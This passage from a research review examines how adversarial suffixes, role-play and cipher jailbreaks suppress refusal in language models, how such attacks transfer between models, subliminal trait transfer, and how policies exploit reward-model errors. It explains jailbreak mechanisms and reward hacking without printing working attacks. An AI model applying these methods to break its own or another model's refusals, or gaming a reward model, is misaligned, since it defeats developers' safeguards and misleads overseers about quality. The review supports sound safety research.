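and the shares of all the tokens add up to 1. In one example, the harmful instruction's share began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15 onwards. Over the upper half of the layers, adversarial suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including ordinary prose, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak.

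Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, which leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The trend remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the comparison using only attempts that ended in refusal. This check addresses the possibility that a large share is a by-product of success, since a model about to comply may process its prompt differently.

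Their defence also supports this. It reduces the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. Success on a fixed set of attacks fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen 2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by a point or less. The attacks were made beforehand, so these figures do not measure how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

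This mechanism differs from the one that Ilyas and colleagues found in images, where their attacks added a faint pattern that predicts the target class. A suffix might succeed only by crowding out the evidence for refusing, without adding evidence that the request is harmless. The model could still give a relevant answer, because each token of the reply can attend directly to the request. The attention measurements don't show whether suffixes also carry a style or meaning of their own.

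### Predicting which suffixes work

If suffixes work by suppressing refusal, the amount of suppression should predict which suffix works on which request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this on four models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts and tried every suffix on the other 99 prompts, for a total of 990,000 prompt-suffix pairs per model.

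Let a be the activation at the end of a prompt, a′ the activation at the same point once the suffix is there, and v the refusal direction. The suffix push is

a · v − a′ · v

which is positive when the suffix moves the activation away from refusal. The orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that lies at right angles to v, so it captures every change that has nothing to do with the refusal direction. A third measure, a · v, records how strongly the prompt points towards refusal before anyone adds a suffix.

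Ball and colleagues put all three measures into a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each prompt and each suffix. They rescaled the measures to the same spread so that the coefficients could be compared.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Prompt's initial alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
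| Variance explained by the measures | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Variance explained with the baselines added | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. For Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, when the other measures are at their averages. For Llama 3.2 the factor is about 3. The push has the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where the coefficient for the prompt's initial alignment is larger. The orthogonal shift predicts success in all four models when it is the only measure in the regression, but its coefficient turns negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 when the push is included. Suffixes that change the activation a lot probably tend to change it in both ways, so the orthogonal shift's coefficient reflects part of the push's effect when the push is left out.

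These large effects explain less than they seem to. Ball and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, chose the layer whose direction best controls refusal. Once an activation has moved away from that direction, the model is already likely to answer, so we should expect the push to predict success. The regression helps to show where in the model a suffix takes effect, but not which property of the suffix produces the push. For Llama 3.2, it doesn't show even the location very well. Most of what the full regression explains there comes from the baselines, so some prompts are easier to attack and some suffixes are stronger for reasons that the three measures miss.

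In all four models, suffixes worked slightly better on requests similar to the one they were made for. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variance when Ball and colleagues computed it from the model's own activations, and at most 0.6% when they used a separate model that compares the meaning of sentences. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for and worked on others. If suffixes exploited something about the topic of a request, similarity should matter more, so these results suggest that suffixes mostly act on a refusal mechanism that many kinds of request share.

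### Separate features for harm and refusal

Suppressing refusal doesn't necessarily remove the model's internal signs that a request is harmful. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into separate features. They searched for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harm. They called the features that appeared in every category refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and treated those that appeared only in some categories as harm features.

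Forcing the harm features to negative values reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a much larger random set of features reduced it by 5% and 19%, respectively. So the harm features help activate the refusal features, and an attack could prevent refusal by suppressing either the harm features or the refusal features.

To see where jailbreaks disrupt refusal, Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests disguised as innocent ones and had GPT-4o rewrite them in plainly harmful terms. They kept only the cases where the model being studied refused the plain version. The table shows how much feature activity fell from the plain version to the disguised one.

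| | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, successful attacks greatly weakened the refusal features, while failed attacks did not. In Llama, the harm features hardly changed, so the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse. The Gemma result is less clear because successful jailbreaks weakened both kinds of feature. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes similar findings by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They found that a model can still represent a request as harmful during a jailbreak that suppresses refusal.

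Yeo and colleagues also studied suffixes, using readable phrases that present the request as fiction or satire. These phrases reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. Yeo and colleagues found unreadable suffixes ineffective on both models, but Ben-Tov and colleagues found some that worked. Whether a model is reported to resist suffixes may therefore depend on how hard the researchers searched and how they scored success.

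### Jailbreaks that people can read

Many jailbreaks need no automated search. In a typical role-play attack, the user asks the model to answer as a character who follows no rules. Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why such prompts work and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023.

Wei and colleagues called one explanation competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. A role-play prompt gives detailed instructions for playing a character, which the model has learned to follow, and sets up a text in which a refusal would be out of character. In other attacks, the user asks for a reply that opens with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, but once the model has written such an opening, it is unlikely to continue with a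 refusal. When they replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers. The attack therefore depended on what the words meant, which is not obviously true of an unreadable suffix.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a vast range of text before its safety training, which covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand requests in unusual forms, such as ciphers or rare languages, that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues argue that this could be worse in larger models, whose abilities may grow faster than the coverage of their safety training. In their tests, attacks based on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts.

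Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary adversarial examples because a jailbreak draws out an ability the model has and does not simply cause a mistake. But deciding whether to refuse is a kind of classification, and the 2019 definitions fit readable attacks on that decision surprisingly well. Most requests for fiction are harmless, so a fictional frame is a useful feature for predicting that the model should answer. An attacker can add the frame to a harmful request without changing the right response, which makes the feature non-robust. Plainly worded signs of harm are useful for predicting that the model should refuse, and an attacker can remove them with a cipher. The definitions allow non-robust features that people can see and understand.

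This fit is easy to achieve, though, because the definition is broad enough to cover features that carry little information about the data, as Nakkiran showed for images. For readable jailbreaks, the two explanations from 2023 are more useful because they identify which part of training went wrong. The 2019 account would add something if unreadable suffixes work through similar cues in a form that people cannot recognise.

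### Jailbreaks as unfamiliar inputs

A more recent account treats jailbreaks as inputs outside the range of the model's training. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, start with typos. Typos leave the meaning of a text intact, so they belong to the perturbation set as much as a suffix does. They trained a small model on simple, typo-free stories, then tested it on stories with a typo in every word. A sparse autoencoder found nearly 30% more active features in the middle of the network. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar increase on MMLU questions with typos, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when only 5% of the words contained one. Suresh and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar input activates spurious features, which interfere with the model's processing.

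They applied the same method to 9,938 jailbreak prompts, comparing those that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B with those that failed. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, the average successful prompt activated 10.2 and the average failed prompt activated 5.3. This comparison is partly circular because they chose those features for their correlation with success. Successful prompts also activated more features overall, which is better evidence.

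They then fine-tuned the model so that, at the last token of a successful jailbreak, its features moved towards the average for failed jailbreaks. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. The model's MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.09%, and it wrongly refused 3.0% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 3.5% before, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

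This is an impressive defence, at least against prompts from the same collection, but it is weaker evidence for the theory. Training a model to process successful jailbreaks as it processes refused ones should increase refusals whether or not surplus features caused the problem. Suresh and colleagues also used the procedure to improve question answering on error-filled speech transcripts, where accuracy rose from 49% to 58%. Accuracy on the clean versions, which were supposed to be the familiar inputs, rose almost as much, from 60% to 68%, so the procedure evidently does more than correct for unfamiliarity.

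If the account is right, it competes with the explanation based on non-robust features. A pattern that never occurs in the training data cannot have predicted anything there, so the model's response to it would be an accident of how the network generalises. Many spurious features that each contribute a little would look more like the interference that Stevinson and colleagues studied. But a prompt can also be unusual for safety training and ordinary for the rest of the training data. This is mismatched generalisation again, and the features that such a prompt activates may be good ones.

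### What transfer shows for language models

The transfer of attacks between models was important evidence that image classifiers share features, but transfer between language models is less consistent and harder to interpret.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Some models had learned to refuse by imitating example answers. Others, including the Llama 2 and Gemma chat models, had gone through preference training, which rewards answers that people prefer. Suffixes made on imitation-trained models sometimes transferred to other imitation-trained models, but on average they did not increase harmful answers from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes also did not transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Those made on Llama 2 13B raised its own rate of harmful answers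 by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues reproduced earlier reports of transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, although OpenAI may have blocked the known attacks by then.

Meade and colleagues do not claim that transferable suffixes are impossible, and later work has found suffixes that succeed more often on preference-trained models, including the two Llama models that Ball and colleagues attacked. Still, if these suffixes relied on a fragile pattern that any model learns from ordinary text, preference training should not affect their transfer so much. Some of the easily attacked models that Meade and colleagues studied started from the same pretrained weights as Llama 2 7B Chat. This suggests that the difference comes more from safety training than from the text the models learned from.

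Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 often worked on Qwen, but the reverse was rarely true. When suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the suffix push again predicted which attacks would work. Perhaps both models refuse in a similar way but Llama 3.2 needs a harder push, so a suffix strong enough for Llama 3.2 is more than strong enough for Qwen. Too few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to test this.

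Transfer between prompts within one model is even weaker evidence about the data. If the same direction controls refusal for many kinds of request, a suffix that suppresses it for one request will often suppress it for others. Transfer between models can have a similar cause. Developers teach refusal with similar examples, and some train their models on the answers of other chat models, so safety training may give two models refusal mechanisms with the same weakness. A suffix could exploit that weakness in both models without containing anything that predicts a harmless request in ordinary text, which the 2019 account requires.

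Similar safety training cannot fully explain why jailbreaks transfer between models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open models, using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether the same prompts, out of 10,000 harmless ones, had nearby activations in both. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

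To test whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts only. This raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and jailbreaks transferred better afterwards in all three pairs they tried. The imitating model had seen none of the other model's refusals, so it could not have copied the refusal training directly. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text in general, not only gaps in their safety training.

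That is closer to the 2019 account, but it doesn't show that non-robust features are the explanation. As with image classifiers, two models may also share meaningful features or compress their data in similar ways.

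## Whether unreadable prompts carry patterns that other models can learn

For images, the learnability test gave better evidence of non-robust features than transfer did. Researchers have run several similar experiments on language models, and two groups use them to argue that unreadable prompts are features rather than bugs. None of these experiments involved training a new model on relabelled jailbreaks and then testing it on ordinary requests, so they are only indirect evidence about the 2019 account.

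### Suffixes that set the style of an answer

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, set out to show that adversarial suffixes can be features, and began by building suffixes from harmless data. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had Llama 2 7B Chat write the answers in one format, either as poems or as point-by-point lists. GPT-4 filtered out anything harmful or of low quality. They then searched for a single suffix e that makes the model F give the formatted answer t_i to every prompt p_i, by minimising

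(1/N) · Σ CrossEntropy( F(p_i followed by e), t_i )

This search does not reward harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues then added each suffix to 500 harmless prompts to test whether it produced the intended format, and to 520 harmful requests to test whether it stopped the model from refusing.

| Model and suffix | Harmless prompts answered in the intended format | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
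| Llama 2 7B, list suffix | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, poem suffix | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, list suffix | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Mistral 7B, poem suffix | 77.0% | 66.8% |

The list suffix shows that a string optimised only for harmless formatting can break refusal. But on Llama 2 the poem suffix controlled the format just as well and did not break refusal, so a strong stylistic feature is not enough to break it. The difference remained when Zhao and colleagues optimised the suffix's internal vectors directly, without requiring them to match real tokens, so a weak search doesn't explain it. The list suffix then broke refusal on 99.4% of harmful requests and the poem suffix on only 3.8%, although the poem suffix produced poems 96.4% of the time.

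They also compared the model's last internal state for the prompt alone, for the suffix alone, and for the two together. With the poem suffix, the combined state had a correlation of 0.95 with the prompt's state and 0.54 with the suffix's. With the list suffix, the figures were 0.47 and 0.78. The list suffix evidently had more control over what Llama 2 did next, though the correlations don't show why. One possibility is that a list has to open with something like "1.", which leaves little room for a refusal, while a refusal can be written as a poem. If so, the list suffix works like the readable jailbreaks that ask for an agreeable opening, and no hidden pattern is needed to explain its effect.

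In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues searched for suffixes that make a model give harmful answers, added these suffixes to harmless prompts, and read the answers for signs of a common style. One suffix made the model answer in the style of a program in BASIC, an old programming language, and another made it repeat itself. Each suffix produced its style on 54% to 63% of harmless prompts and got the model to answer about 90% of harmful ones. They also found that fine-tuning several models on harmless answers in a distinctive format could greatly weaken the models' refusals.

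They admit that some of their suffixes produced no style they could recognise, and say that such a suffix may contain either no feature or one they missed. This makes the general claim hard to refute, because a suffix with no visible style can always be said to have a hidden one.

The evidence also doesn't meet the 2019 definition, which requires a feature to predict the correct label on ordinary data. Zhao and colleagues show that a suffix can control how a model answers many different prompts, but not that a request for a list in ordinary data is a sign that the model should answer. It may well be, since most requests for lists are harmless, but people can see and name that feature. The image experiments were surprising because the useful patterns were invisible. Zhao and colleagues accept that they studied only features people can identify, and that others may exist.

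### Gibberish that keeps its message

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, studied unreadable text that has nothing to do with refusal. They start from an ordinary sentence S, shuffle its words and insert exclamation marks. They then swap tokens one at a time to find the string x that maximises

Σ over M and t of log P_M( S | x, t )

where M is one of two models, Mistral 7B or Vicuna 7B, and t is a task such as translating x into ordinary language. The search therefore favours strings from which both models can recover the original sentence. One of the originals states that the share price of a company called GoldMine Inc. rose by 20% last week. Its rewritten version is full of fragments of code and German, but it still contains "stock", "price", "Inc." and "20%".

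To test whether other models could use these strings, Duan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent facts about fictional people and companies, so that no model could answer from memory. They rewrote the facts as gibberish and asked questions about them in plain English. They did the same with 100 simple maths problems. The table gives the mean accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

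| Text the model received | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Rewritten as gibberish | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The strings carry information from one model to another, but the search that produced them selected for this. The search for an adversarial suffix selects only for a change in the model's answer, so a suffix could succeed without carrying any information.

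Duan and colleagues' instruction-tuning experiment comes closer to testing whether other models can learn from unreadable prompts. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and had GPT-4 shorten the instructions. They then rewrote the instructions as gibberish and left the answers in plain English. They trained three base models on each of four versions of the set, in which the instructions were gibberish, natural, random tokens, or empty. The table shows the average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many benchmarks.

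| Instructions in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Gibberish | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Empty | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |

In a separate comparison of chat answers, the models trained on gibberish won 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the time against their counterparts trained on natural text, where 50% would mean equal quality. The models trained with random or empty instructions did much worse.

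The models learned nearly as much from gibberish instructions as from readable ones. The two controls matter because the answers were always in plain English, and a model can learn a good deal from answers alone. For Llama 3 70B, gibberish instructions had a large advantage over both controls, about 0.12. For Llama 3 8B, their advantage over empty instructions was only 0.03. On the multiple-choice questions, the 8B model did best with empty instructions (0.579, against 0.545 with natural ones).

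Duan and colleagues also trained four models on maths problems in gibberish, using 14,886 examples built from 1,333 problems. On new problems in gibberish, these models averaged 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on natural problems and less than 15% after training on random or empty ones. So the gibberish must have regularities of its own that a model can learn. The new problems were in gibberish too, so this was not a learnability test. For maths, Duan and colleagues report that training on gibberish did not match training on natural problems, and they suspect that the problems were too long for the search to rewrite well.

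### Keywords that people can read

People can also read parts of these strings, which is a serious problem for the claim that they carry hidden features. If a model answers a question about GoldMine because the string still contains "stock", "price" and "20%", then robust content is transferring, with noise around it.

Much of the evidence in Duan and colleagues supports this reading. They deleted one token at a time from the gibberish maths problems and measured how far the model's final internal state moved. The tokens that mattered most were mainly those also in the original problem. They acknowledge that their search leaves original words in place, and that results were much worse when they barred those words.

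They reply that keywords alone are not enough. When they kept only the most influential 70% of the tokens in each natural maths problem, Llama 3 70B solved 24% of the problems, compared with 75% for the gibberish versions. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it looks, because in their own example, the shortened problem about starfish has lost the number 14 and can't be solved without it, while the gibberish version still contains every number.

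The shuffled text is a better control because it keeps all the original words, and it still does much worse than the gibberish. The search must therefore add something beyond the words, perhaps hints about which of them belong together. It is unclear whether people could use the same hints, and giving the strings to human readers would help to find out.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that make a model produce a chosen continuation. They analysed 208 of them on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose training data are public. They could shorten 73.2% of the prompts without changing the output, so some of the strange text was padding to reach ten tokens. The final token could almost never be removed without changing the output, and it usually led into the continuation as naturally as a word in ordinary text would.

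They then tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common alternatives. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of substitutes. Others had few, and these were often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Finally, the four researchers marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so their judgement at least partly tracked how hard a token was to replace. But they could see the model's output while judging, which made the task easier than working from the prompt alone.

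Unreadable prompts that transfer between models also tend to contain readable words. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for garbled prompts that lead Vicuna 7B to give the same answers as a natural prompt. They tried 100 of these on other models and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The top rating went to 75 of Gemini Pro's answers, 62 of GPT-4's and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. One natural prompt asks for two ways to aerate soil, and its garbled twin still contains "aerate soil" and most of "two ways". The search for these 100 prompts started from GPT-4's readable guess at the original, so keywords were likely to survive. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite earlier work in which the prompts that transferred best had a larger share of English words.

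At least some of the odd tokens matter, though. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing random tokens damaged the garbled prompts more than natural ones. A garbled prompt about star formation also matched the model's original behaviour more closely than a fluent paraphrase did. The unreadable part may adjust the readable part's message, but these experiments cannot show whether it does so through patterns that other models would also learn from ordinary text.

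### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning avoids the keyword problem because the training data contain no words. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. The "student" starts as a copy of the same model without the system prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the cat.

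The student has learned something real from data that look meaningless to people. This resembles how the 2019 networks learned from wrongly labelled pictures, but those networks started from their own weights, while subliminal learning works well mainly when the student and teacher start from the same weights.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using one million number sequences written by a Qwen 2.5 7B model with a preference for cats. A student that started from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same sequences, named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

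Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why the weights matter. They average the teacher's activations h over many prompts x, with and without the system prompt about cats, to get

v = average over x of [ h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

Adding v to a model's activations has much the same effect as the system prompt. It makes the model more likely to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student can learn to write those numbers by shifting its own activations in nearly the same direction, which also makes it more likely to mention cats. When Blank and colleagues removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, this transfer almost disappeared.

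On this account, the numbers are linked to cats because both depend on the same direction in one model's activations, so another model could not discover the link from the world's text. Blank and colleagues found that students learned even randomly chosen directions, which have no meaning. They also found that the trait directions of another model, OLMo 3 7B, made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict. The link therefore depends mostly on how one model happens to store its concepts, which makes it closer to a model-specific flaw than to a non-robust feature of the data.

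Transfer does not require shared weights, but it is usually weak between independently trained models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used families of small models that differ only in their starting weights, or only in their training data or its order. It counted a student as affected if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. Among students from the same Pythia model as their teacher, 97% were affected, and the median increase in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different data order, 19% were affected, with a median increase of 0.8 points. In the OLMo family, the corresponding shares were 86% and 37%, and the median increases were 9.6 and 2.5 points.

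When traits pass more easily between models, readable content may be the reason. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions in English, and researchers filter out every mention of the trait. The trait can still pass between model families. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, from a teacher that favored Catholicism, and found that about one answer in 200 still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and used a stricter filter, students picked up the preference about half as often in one comparison.

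A toy version of subliminal learning shows how shared starting weights can produce a false positive in the learnability test. The teacher is a small network with one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs that have no labels. After the teacher has learned to classify digits, a student with the same starting weights trains only to copy the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits without ever seeing one. It would pass a learnability test on real, unseen pictures, although the noise contains no pattern that predicts a digit. There was a similar worry about Wallace's networks, which learned from another network's mistakes. To rule this out, the test has to use a new model with different starting weights.

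Training choices can also stop a student model from learning a pattern that is in the data, so a single failed attempt to learn from unreadable data is weak evidence that it carries no pattern. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding a small, restricted set of weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this. With 25,800 sequences, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change, but with 500,000 sequences both methods worked. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual procedure with a system prompt produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

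### A relabelled dataset of suffixes

The direct test would be a language-model counterpart of the relabelled image dataset. It could work as follows.

1. Take a chat model A that refuses harmful requests, and collect equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.
2. For each request, choose a target, either "answer" or "refuse", and search for an unreadable suffix that pushes A towards it. A random version draws the target by lot. A deterministic version always picks the wrong one.
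3. Store the request and its suffix with the target as the label.
4. Train a new model B on the stored examples to predict the label. B needs its own starting weights and no earlier safety training.
5. Test B on new requests that have no suffix, and report its accuracy on harmful and harmless ones separately.

Every label in the deterministic version would look wrong to a person, as in the dataset Ilyas and colleagues built. A model that learned only from the visible requests would answer the harmful ones and refuse the rest.

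If B instead sorts both kinds of ordinary request well above chance, the suffixes must contain something that also helps to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in normal text. This would be good evidence that the 2019 account applies to suffixes, and it would suggest that a newly trained chat model will probably have the same weakness. To address the keyword objection, the search should avoid readable words, and people should try to guess the labels from the suffixes alone, since success would mean that the features are ones people can read.

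If B succeeds only when it starts from A's weights, the explanation is subliminal learning, and the suffixes reflect how A in particular works. Small families of models like those Tang and colleagues used would suit this comparison because researchers can vary the starting weights while holding the training data fixed, but they would first have to train the models to refuse.

B might also label new suffixed requests correctly while doing no better than chance on ordinary ones. The suffixes would then share a pattern that a model can learn but that doesn't help with ordinary text. This seems the most likely outcome if suffixes work by drawing attention away from the request, because they would succeed without adding any evidence that the request is harmless. It would also fit the maths experiment in which training on gibberish mainly helped models read more gibberish.

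Such a result would need careful interpretation, because a suffix is separate from the request. B could learn to rely only on the suffix, and would then have learned nothing that applies to requests without one. An image attack changes the same pixels that show the cat, so a network cannot separate the attack from the cat as easily. Researchers could reduce the problem by spreading the changes through the request as typos and synonyms, although that would test a different attack. They could also run the same procedure with suffixes built to fool A but not other models, as Nakkiran did for images. If B learned equally little from those and from suffixes that transfer, then whatever makes a suffix transfer is probably not a pattern that B could learn from this kind of training.

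The resources needed to build the dataset are an obstacle, since Duan and colleagues had enough to rewrite only 1,333 maths problems for training. But Ball and colleagues' study of transfer produced enough suffixes for a first attempt at building half of the dataset, the half in which suffixes turn refusals into answers.

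## What optimisation finds in a reward model

Breaking a chat model's refusals takes a deliberate attack, but training a model to score higher on a reward model tends to find the reward model's errors even though nobody is looking for them.

### How developers train and use a reward model

A reward model r learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x. Write y₊ for the answer that a person chose and y₋ for the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y₊ is

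1 / ( 1 + exp( r(x, y₋) − r(x, y₊) ) )

and training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. A single score therefore means little by itself.

As with images, training will use any feature that helps to predict these choices, such as an answer's length.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy.

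The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from its starting point π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average over answers y from π of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

which is zero if nothing has changed. Its unit is the nat. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its start.

The cost of best-of-n selection follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below the selected one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of n answers, values near 1 are more likely, with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density, which comes to

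ln n − (n − 1)/n

The true KL divergence is lower than the formula's value when the model can write the same answer twice, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the formula as an upper bound.

A KL budget limits how far the policy moves, much as a perturbation set limits changes to an image, but it lets the policy's answers become better or worse. A higher score may therefore reflect a real improvement, and researchers have to measure quality separately to find out.

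Researchers had compared this problem to adversarial examples by 2018. They suggested that a system in training might exploit a reward model's weakness to adversarial inputs, but noted that it would have to produce those inputs through its own actions, while an attacker can usually construct any input. In one experiment from that time, an agent learned an Atari game from a fixed reward model, and its predicted reward kept rising while its actual score collapsed. A language model can in principle write any string, but it starts out writing ordinary text, so training will reach some of the reward model's errors much sooner than others.

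### Where true quality peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation against a reward model continues. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

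The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The fall is overoptimisation. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n selection: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

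If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of R for best-of-n selection is 1 − 0.5·d, so true reward peaks at d = 2. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

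Ten samples give 83% of the possible gain in true reward. With 24 million samples, the selected answer has the highest proxy score but is on average no better than a single random answer. If β were half as large, the peak would move to d = 4 and true reward would reach 2, but this would take 24 million samples. Overoptimisation would then hardly matter for best-of-n selection. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the reward model gets larger.

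With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the same α and β, it would be at d = 20, or about 400 nats, although in practice the two methods have different coefficients. Reinforcement learning takes much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve answers and to damage them. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. KL divergence also counts changes to the policy that don't affect the score, and a small, well-aimed change can affect the score a lot.

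Random error in the scores cannot explain why quality falls. Suppose that a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average quality is

s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, only half of any apparent gain is real, but quality still rises with the score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a setting where the true reward can be computed exactly. Adding noise to the reward lowered the final true reward gradually and then had little further effect. With one type of proxy, however, the gap between proxy and true reward widened from the first training steps.

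Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within the range of lengths in that data. The reward model then scores very long answers highly too, although the extra length no longer helps. Length is then close to a non-robust feature, because it predicts quality until optimisation makes answers longer than those in the data. But a reward model could also score unfamiliar answers highly by accident, without relying on any pattern that was useful in the data, and the curves would look the same in either case.

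### More comparisons and repeated rounds

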